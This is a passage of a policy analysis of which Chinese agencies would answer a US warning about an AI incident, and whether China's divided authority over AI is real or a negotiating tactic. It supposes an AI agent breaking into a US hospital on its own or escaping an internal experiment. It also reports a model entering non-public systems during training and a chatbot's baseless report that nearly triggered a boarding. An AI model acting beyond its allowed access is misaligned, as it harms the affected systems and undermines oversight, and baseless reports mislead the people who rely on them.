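2. **The company decides what it has to report.** Its lawyers might doubt that the four-hour rule applies. The CAC's grading guide measures harm mainly by its effects in China, such as how many people in a province lose a service, and the duty falls most clearly on the operator of the damaged network. Here that operator is an American hospital. The company does have a duty under the 2023 Measures if a customer misused the agent. If the agent acted on its own, the position is less clear, although a call from CNCERT would probably settle the matter.

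3. **The report goes up.** If the company and the provincial office each used all the time allowed for a major incident, the CAC in Beijing would know by 9 a.m., or 8 p.m. in Washington. The CAC would probably tell the police ministry and MIIT. For an incident that had already reached the American government, it would presumably also inform Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and He Lifeng's office.

4. **Someone stops the agent.** The company can do this in minutes and needs no permission. If it refused, the CAC could order it to suspend the service under the 2023 Measures. MIIT, which licenses telecoms and data-centre companies, could have them cut the connection, and the police could order a shutdown if they found a breach of the computer security regulations. Three authorities can thus stop the same service, which makes a refusal unlikely to last long. It also creates a risk that each waits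 for another to act.

5. **Someone answers Washington.** CNCERT could report that the traffic had stopped. Only a political office would be likely to say that the break-in was an accident, since that amounts to a statement on behalf of the state. The Foreign Ministry or He Lifeng's team would draft it, and the CAC would have to supply the facts.

The Americans would then want the agent's logs, which record the instructions it received and what it did. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, so some evidence should exist. But Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. The FBI could send a formal request to China's Ministry of Justice under the two countries' 2000 legal assistance agreement, but that process would take far too long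 to help a hospital that afternoon.

The channel's terms could solve part of this by listing a few facts that each side may release without further approval, such as the time of the incident, the model's name, whether it was still running and how to block it. China's competent authorities would have to approve the list in advance, and the CAC would be the natural body to propose it.

The incident in the example would be harder to handle if the agent ran on weights that an American criminal had downloaded, because the Chinese company could publish advice but could not switch the agent off. It would also be harder if the agent had escaped from an internal experiment. EconoTimes reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. The 2023 Measures would not cover a Chinese model at that stage.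 The company would still have general cybersecurity duties, so the authorities could act on the break-in, but perhaps nobody outside the company would know that the model existed.

Washington would find it harder to establish whether someone in China had meant to attack the hospital. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". Bessent has already alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models have been used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported, so Washington would put little trust in a bare denial. Evidence that the company had stopped the agent, and technical details that American investigators could check against the hospital's records, would be more convincing.

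### The same warning about a military system

Now suppose the agent belongs to a PLA unit that uses AI for hacking. The warning arrives the same way, and CNCERT's engineer traces the traffic to a network that is not on any civilian register.

Almost none of the rules in the example apply to a military unit's network. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the CMC, and the Data Security Law does the same for military data. The unit has no duty to tell the CAC within four hours. The police and MIIT cannot make it disconnect, so only its commanders could stop the agent. CNCERT would have to refer the matter up, probably through the CAC to Cai Qi's office, which could raise it with Xi or with the CMC's own staff.

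CNCERT's reply could mislead Washington even if it were true. If it said that no Chinese company had reported an incident, American officials might take this as a denial by the Chinese state, and a hostile one if they had evidence of military involvement. The same problem would arise if the agent belonged to the Ministry of State Security, which American prosecutors have accused of hiring private hackers. That ministry could learn of the warning through consultations within the government and have good reason to say nothing.

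A chatbot's error has reportedly already brought American troops close to boarding a Chinese cargo ship. According to the Huxiu commentary, CNN reported on 18 September that an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study the ship, which was in the Middle East. According to the chatbot's report, the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst saw that the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said they did not know about the matter.

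The commentary suggests that this near miss led to the channel, because CNN's report appeared two days before the New York talks. The timing is weak evidence, since Trump and Xi had agreed on an AI dialogue in May and neither government has linked the two events. The case is still a good test of the channel's design. If the boarding had gone ahead, an American AI error would have put troops on a Chinese civilian ship, and the urgent question would have been whether they would withdraw. A CNCERT engineer could have done little with a call about this. The call would have had to reach the Chinese military and an American commander able to recall the troops.

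Military incidents therefore need a second line, and the telephone link between the two defence ministries is the obvious one. The channel's terms could require each side to send a warning over both lines at once if it might involve armed forces, so that the civilian desk does not reply for the military. The CMC would then have to name an officer authorised to say "we are checking" without waiting for Xi. The memorandum that the two militaries are still finalising would be a sensible place to write this down, though published accounts of it do not mention AI.

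### Checking models, data centres and test methods

The scholar Gilad Abiri points out in Caixin that a warning helps only after something has gone wrong, and proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent wants to exchange testing standards alongside the channel, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). Any promise about testing raises the question of who in China could show foreigners that a company had kept it.

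CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and probably CNCERT can already **test any model** that a company has released. To test an unreleased model, they would need the company's consent or an order from the leadership, because none of them has a known power to make a company hand one over.

The results might then stay in China. The revised State Secrets Law of 2024 also protects "work secrets", unclassified information that government bodies and public institutions must not disclose because a leak would do harm. CNCERT and CAICT would have to consider this before sending anyone a report on a weakness in a leading Chinese model. If the authorities had classed the data as "important", the company would also need a CAC security assessment to send them abroad. Since March 2024, companies may assume their data are not important unless the authorities have told them or publicly announced otherwise,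 which leaves some room for a company that wants to cooperate.

**Data centre inspections** would matter if the two countries ever limited how much computing power a company may use for training. Several Chinese bodies can enter data centres for their own purposes. The police and the CAC check cybersecurity, MIIT licenses commercial data centres, and the NDRC plans the national computing network. No public rule requires any of them to count chips or measure a training run to reassure another government.

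The owners would resist foreign visitors, too. Some Chinese data centres may contain American chips that arrived in breach of US export controls, and an inspector would find them. An engineer who showed the visitors around would also have to consider the Counter-Espionage Law, which since 2023 has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests" even if they are unclassified. The engineer would be safe only with clear written authorisation for the visit.

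China lets foreigners inspect one industry, chemicals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors have made several hundred visits to Chinese sites, and a national office within MIIT prepares the companies and escorts the inspectors. The inspections depend on a treaty, domestic regulations for controlled chemicals and rules that protect business secrets, and an AI agreement would need equivalents of all three. This experience gives MIIT a better claim than the CAC to receive foreign inspectors, though its chemical specialists would need training to tell what a computer cluster was doing.

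**Exchanging test methods** is the easiest of the three because nobody has to hand over a model or give access to a building. TC260's standards are already public, and the Shanghai laboratory has published its approach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested in EconoTimes that cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. Chinese and American testers could each run the other's published tests on the same open model and compare the scores, which would show whether a "high" hacking risk means the same thing in both countries.

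A good test of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons contains questions and answers that might help someone make them, so both governments would probably withhold the most useful part. They could share the scoring rules and a few harmless sample questions instead.

CnAISDA could organise such an exchange, since its members include both testers and scholars with foreign contacts. But the international network of AI safety institutes did not include China when it began in November 2024, and CnAISDA's members would need permission to work with an American government institute on anything sensitive. They could agree to share only their own research. The CAC would have to take part, directly or through TC260, if the results affected which Chinese models could go on sale.

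## Is the division of authority real or a negotiating tactic

If an American warning about an AI incident brought no useful answer, officials in Washington might not know whether the CAC, the police and the diplomats were still arguing over who should reply, or whether Beijing was using that argument as an excuse to stay silent. The same doubt applies to earlier talks in which the Chinese side was slow or vague, or came without the people who controlled the conduct under discussion. Political scientists who study Chinese government have mostly treated divided authority as real, while writers on Chinese diplomacy pay more attention to what a delegation can gain by seeming to have little authority.

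### Fragmented authoritarianism

In *Policy Making in China*, Lieberthal and Oksenberg (1988) studied how Chinese officials made energy decisions, including the plan for a dam at the Three Gorges. Their work led to the model called fragmented authoritarianism. Western political scientists have relied on this model more than on any other since the Deng era, according to the review essay *China's Governance in the New Era of Xi Jinping*.

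Lieberthal set out the reasoning in the introduction to a later volume, Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992). Authority is fragmented below the very top of the system. A large project involves several bodies of similar rank, each able in effect to block it, so they bargain until all of them accept it. The reforms of the 1980s encouraged this bargaining because leaders punished officials less for backing an idea that lost, and many agencies and localities gained their own money outside the central budget.

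Lieberthal was cautious about how widely the model applied. He divided the core of the Chinese state into six groups of bureaucracies, which did not include foreign affairs, and the research behind the model mainly covered the economic group. Scholars had interviewed officials up to the rank of vice minister, but nobody had systematic access to ministers. Other contributors to the volume found much less bargaining in education, personnel management and the armed forces. Lieberthal concluded that officials bargain when money or other tangible resources are at stake and the policy gives them some discretion in carrying it out. He also found that nobody inside the system seriously questioned the top leaders' right to overrule everyone else.

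On this account, the model should fit data centres and chip purchases well and nuclear weapons badly. Another finding in the volume applies to both. In her study of officials' retirement, Melanie Manion found that middle-ranking officials tended to treat a vague policy as no policy and did not carry it out. A Chinese ministry that did nothing about a leader's call for "human control" of AI might therefore be treating the call as too vague to act on, rather than defying him or following a secret plan.

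Andrew Mertha extended the model in 2009 to include outsiders such as journalists and non-governmental organisations, and the Danish scholar Brødsgaard proposed "integrated fragmentation" as an alternative.

Others think Xi has made the model obsolete. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation*, the political scientists Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick argue that the model best fits the 1980s and 1990s, when Beijing deliberately handed power to provinces, ministries and state companies. Under Xi, they say, the leadership sets broad goals and lets agencies choose their methods within unwritten but understood limits, a system they call flexible authoritarianism. A second article from the same institute, *Embedded Authoritarianism in the Xi Jinping Era*, also holds that Xi has transformed the old bargaining system.

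Taylor and Garlick argue, in part, that a truly fragmented state could not have delivered sustained growth and technological progress. But China also grew very fast in the 1980s and 1990s, the decades that they accept the older model fits best.

Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, examined a policy much closer to military AI. Xi made "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian and military industry, a national strategy, and in 2017 he set up a commission under his own chairmanship to run it. His predecessor, Hu Jintao, had not managed to create any body linking the government and the military for this purpose. Even so, Lim found that the NDRC, the armed forces and the agency that supervises state-owned companies appeared to have different aims, and he concluded that it was too early to say whether the fragmented authoritarianism model still held. Four years of Xi's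 chairmanship had apparently not brought these bodies into line, so a single sentence from a summit is unlikely to do so.

### Studies of Chinese negotiators

Richard Solomon's *Chinese Negotiating Behavior*, the best-known American study of Chinese diplomacy, began as a classified study that the National Intelligence Council commissioned from the RAND Corporation in 1981 (Gries 1982, *Conference on Chinese Negotiating Style*, a memo to the director of the CIA). Solomon, a former White House official, interviewed most of the main American participants in talks with China, including Richard Nixon and Zbigniew Brzezinski. Oksenberg, the co-author of the energy study, was also on his list. RAND published the declassified work in 1995, and it later appeared as a book. Solomon describes negotiations as a process that senior Chinese officials manage step by step, and ends with advice for Americans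 who face them.

In a process managed that way, limited authority is useful to a delegation. An official who must "consult Beijing" gains time, learns how much the other side will offer in the meantime, and can later disown a concession.

*The Chinese at the Negotiating Table* (Wilhelm 1994) describes a 1980s meeting in the United States at which a senior Chinese negotiator accepted an American proposal in principle. A junior member of his team then confided to an American that China probably would not be able to implement it. The Americans lowered their expectations, so China had in effect agreed to the principle while gaining a delay in acting on it. Wilhelm thinks the breach of discipline was probably deliberate, because Chinese teams almost never showed differences in front of Americans. But an honest junior official would have said the same thing, and Wilhelm allows that the delay could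 have been due to either inability or reluctance.

Wilhelm's history also includes a case where the lack of authority was plainly real. In December 1969 the American ambassador in Warsaw, Walter Stoessel, approached the Chinese chargé d'affaires, Lei Yang, at a fashion show in the Yugoslav embassy. Lei fled down the back stairs. Premier Zhou Enlai later told Henry Kissinger that Lei had nearly had a heart attack because he had no instructions for such an encounter.

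American opinions of Chinese negotiators have changed with the state of relations. Wilhelm observes that when the two countries were hostile, Americans described the Chinese negotiators as mere messengers. In the 1970s, when agreements came more easily, Americans called them highly effective. A delegation's apparent lack of authority may therefore mean only that the leadership has not decided to make a deal.

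Some studies combine the two approaches. *Chinese Official Negotiators* (2012), a paper from the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Stockholm, identifies four types of Chinese negotiator and attributes their behaviour to bureaucracy as well as traditional culture, revolutionary culture and international practice.

### What an observer could check

Neither literature was written to predict the cases since 2015, so the predictions below are inferences. Each concerns something visible from outside the Chinese government.

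| What to check | If the division is real | If it is a tactic |
|---|---|---|
| What ministries say in public | They sometimes contradict each other, even when China gains nothing by it | They keep to one line; doubts reach foreigners in private, at useful moments |
| When delays end | When a leader steps in, even if the other side has conceded nothing | When the other side concedes something |
| Unrelated disputes, such as Taiwan | Each body protects its own talks, so some channels stay open | Beijing closes unrelated channels together to apply pressure |
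| Which promises fail | Mostly those that depend on agencies absent from the talks | Those that have become costly, whoever was at the table |

Public contradictions are rare in these cases. None is known from the 2015 cyber talks or the military talks. In Geneva the Chinese side issued a single readout, and after the Shenzhen summit the PLA's news site republished Xinhua's text. In the one visible mismatch, MOFCOM and the Foreign Ministry gave different accounts of where the 2026 AI dialogue would continue. China gained nothing obvious from this, so it is weak evidence that the division is real. The lack of other contradictions proves little, because Party members are allowed to argue before a decision but not after it, which would hide real disagreements too.

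It is harder to tell whether delays reflect a real division of authority or a negotiating tactic. Beijing gave way on the 2015 cyber agreement in return for a private assurance on sanctions, which fits both explanations. The hotline then started late, which is harder to explain as a tactic because Beijing had no known concession left to extract. Military contact resumed in 2023 and the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons appeared in 2024, both after the presidents had agreed, which again fits either explanation. The second round of the Geneva talks never took place, though the American election may explain that.

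Beijing took four months to show who would lead its side of the 2026 AI dialogue. This is the best diplomatic evidence that the division is real, because no account of the delay mentions a concession that Beijing was holding out for. The November round is less clear, because Beijing may have postponed it in protest at the new American chip rule.

Beijing's responses to unrelated disputes show how much the centre can control. It suspended the maritime talks in 2022 and the nuclear talks in 2024, both times over Taiwan. The PLA ran the first and the Foreign Ministry the second, and the two have no common superior below Xi. Beijing did not suspend the 2015 cyber dialogue in this way, and the Geneva talks lasted only a day. Trade disputes have not led it to suspend the naval or farm talks.

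Paul Midler, who writes about doing business in China, told The Washington Times (2019) that Chinese negotiators like to withdraw a whole deal at a critical moment and blame an outside factor, which reminds foreigners how much they want the deal. The Taiwan suspensions look similar, but Midler says the bad news nearly always comes with an apology, whereas Beijing blamed Washington and did not pretend that anyone lacked authority.

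The record of broken promises gives the clearest result, and it goes against the simplest version of the division argument, that agencies break promises they did not negotiate. After the 2015 cyber agreement, Americans came to blame violations mainly on the Ministry of State Security, which had attended the dialogue, rather than on the PLA, which had not. PLA officers negotiated the 2014 rules for ships and aircraft themselves, and Chinese pilots still made risky intercepts. The Geneva talks produced no promises, outsiders cannot check the Lima or Shenzhen statements, and the 2026 dialogue is too recent to judge.

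| Case | Public contradictions | Delays | Unrelated disputes | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agreement, 2015 | None known; fits both | Agreement fits both; hotline suggests division | No test | Against division: an agency that attended got most of the blame |
| Military agreements, 1998–2026 | None known; fits both | Fits both | Suggests central control | Against division: the PLA broke rules it had negotiated |
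| Geneva, 2024 | None known; fits both | Unclear because of the American election | No test | No promises made |
| Statements on weapons, 2024 and 2026 | None known; fits both | Fits both | Suggests central control | Cannot be checked |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | One mismatch; suggests division | Choice of lead suggests division; November unclear | Selective delay suggests central control, if the chip rule caused it | Too early |

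Most of the entries don't help settle whether the division is real or a tactic. The others suggest that Xi controls whether Chinese officials meet foreigners, and that attendance does not guarantee compliance. The first point is consistent with Lieberthal's model, since he never claimed that ministries could stop a leader from cancelling a meeting. A leader can cancel a meeting with one instruction, but testing every frontier model would need several agencies to cooperate.

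The tactical explanation also requires Chinese officials to claim limited authority, but no published account of these five cases describes one asking for more time or a better offer because another ministry objected. American analysts have mostly inferred the gaps in Chinese officials' authority from lists of delegates. Chinese officials may have made such claims privately, as the junior official did in the 1980s, but the Americans who have spoken about Geneva complained about export controls, not about such claims.

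Domestic policy offers a better test, because there is no foreign negotiator to mislead. The 2023 rules on generative AI became milder between the CAC's draft and the version it issued jointly with six other bodies, and the head of the CAC was still asking other departments for cooperation in December 2026. It is hard to see why Chinese officials would stage these difficulties for Americans. The division of authority is therefore real, at least over civilian AI, though it may not have caused every disappointing result abroad.

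### Whether the division suits Xi

A third possibility is that the division is real and Beijing keeps it on purpose. If several bodies each have a partial claim to a subject, none becomes strong enough to make policy alone, and Xi can take advice from all of them and delay his decision. He can send diplomats to discuss principles and Vice Premier He Lifeng to bargain. He can also let a promise lapse quietly because no single agency was clearly responsible for it.

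Taylor and Garlick come closest to the view that the division is a negotiating tactic. They argue that China's apparent inconsistency abroad is often a deliberate way to disorient rivals, and that the Party quickly disciplines agents who go too far. Their example is CEFC, a private Chinese company that was supposed to promote China's interests in the Czech Republic. A state company replaced CEFC after its senior figures were accused of corruption and it failed to finance the investments it had agreed to.

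Some of the cases fit the view that the division is a negotiating tactic. Beijing could probably put the coast guard under the 2014 rules but has not. When Xi called in July 2026 for measures against loss of control of AI, he did not assign the task to any ministry, and he could have created a single AI authority by now if he wanted one.

But Xi has also spent years reducing such divisions. The 2023 reorganisation put science policy under one commission, and he has given several policy areas to senior Party figures. New technologies cut across existing ministries in every country, so a government can lack an AI ministry without intending to. The theory that Xi keeps authority divided on purpose is also difficult to disprove, because it can explain both cooperation and conflict between ministries as what he wanted. Evidence that he had rejected a proposal for a single AI authority because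 it would limit his choices would make the theory much stronger.

The division may also be a side effect of how Xi has concentrated power. The Fletcher Forum's *The Personalist Republic of China* lists sidelining the premier and the State Council among his methods. A weaker premier can settle fewer disputes between ministries, so more of them go up to Xi, who has limited time, and the ministries wait. This would make delegations slow without anyone planning it.

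Xi is also less free than the theory requires. The Diplomat's *The Power – and Limits – of Xi Jinping* (2023) argues that even he cannot fully carry out his policy preferences. *U.S.-China Trade Impasse*, a War on the Rocks analysis of the trade war in Trump's first term, says he may have hardened his position because of a domestic backlash against conceding too much to Washington. If so, a leader's intervention does not always speed up talks.

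### American delegations have gaps too

Chinese officials could fairly reply that American negotiators often cannot deliver a deal either. In April 1999, US Trade Representative Charlene Barshefsky obtained better terms for China's entry into the World Trade Organization than American businesses had hoped for. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research, President Clinton's foreign policy advisers wanted to accept them, but his domestic advisers warned that Congress would kill a deal without more protection for unions and competing industries. Clinton sided with the domestic advisers and sent her back to ask for more. The two governments agreed on a deal that November, and China joined in 2001.

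Kissinger thought the Warsaw talks were equally empty on both sides. A middle-level official flew in for each meeting with a text for the American ambassador to read out, and the ambassador could then ask little more than a few clarifying questions.

The United States had similar problems in the more recent cases. Its Geneva delegation listed no defence official either, and divisions within the Trump administration reportedly slowed the crisis memorandum of 2026. Divided authority in China therefore cannot by itself explain why the talks achieved so little. Disagreement over chips and a lack of urgency probably explain more.

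A foreign government can read about most American quarrels in the press and ask Congress what it will accept, but it cannot do that in Beijing. Xi, however, does not need votes in a legislature or have to fear that a court will strike down his decisions. An American president who promised mandatory safety tests might be unable to get them through Congress, while Xi could probably impose them within months. The division in China should matter less once Xi has made a subject a priority, and most on subjects he has endorsed only in general terms, such as AI safety.

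### How far the evidence can settle it

The documents that would decide the question are closed, including the instructions Chinese delegations carried to Geneva and New York, ministries' comments on drafts, and the records of the Party commissions. Even in the 1980s, when scholars had unusually good access to Chinese officials, interviewees considered direct questions about core Party operations improper. Solomon had the American negotiating record, which shows what Chinese officials said at the table but not their instructions from Beijing.

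There are also only five cases, and they are closely connected. The same leader was behind almost all the Chinese decisions since 2012, several of the talks were part of the same rounds of summits, and most of the inside accounts come from Americans who had reasons to blame the Chinese side. Adding up the entries in the table would therefore give a false impression of precision.

Authority over civilian AI in China really is divided, as published rules show. The division probably slows Chinese delegations and narrows what they can offer, though this is less certain. There is little evidence that delegations have pleaded limited authority as a negotiating tactic in these cases, and nobody outside the leadership can say whether Xi prefers the division.

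Future talks could produce better evidence. Suppose Xi publicly endorsed a specific measure, such as a list of facts to exchange after an AI incident, and Washington attached no conditions to it. If the CAC and the PLA still had not acted after a year, that would be good evidence that divided authority was the obstacle. If they acted within weeks, earlier delays would look more like the leadership's choice.
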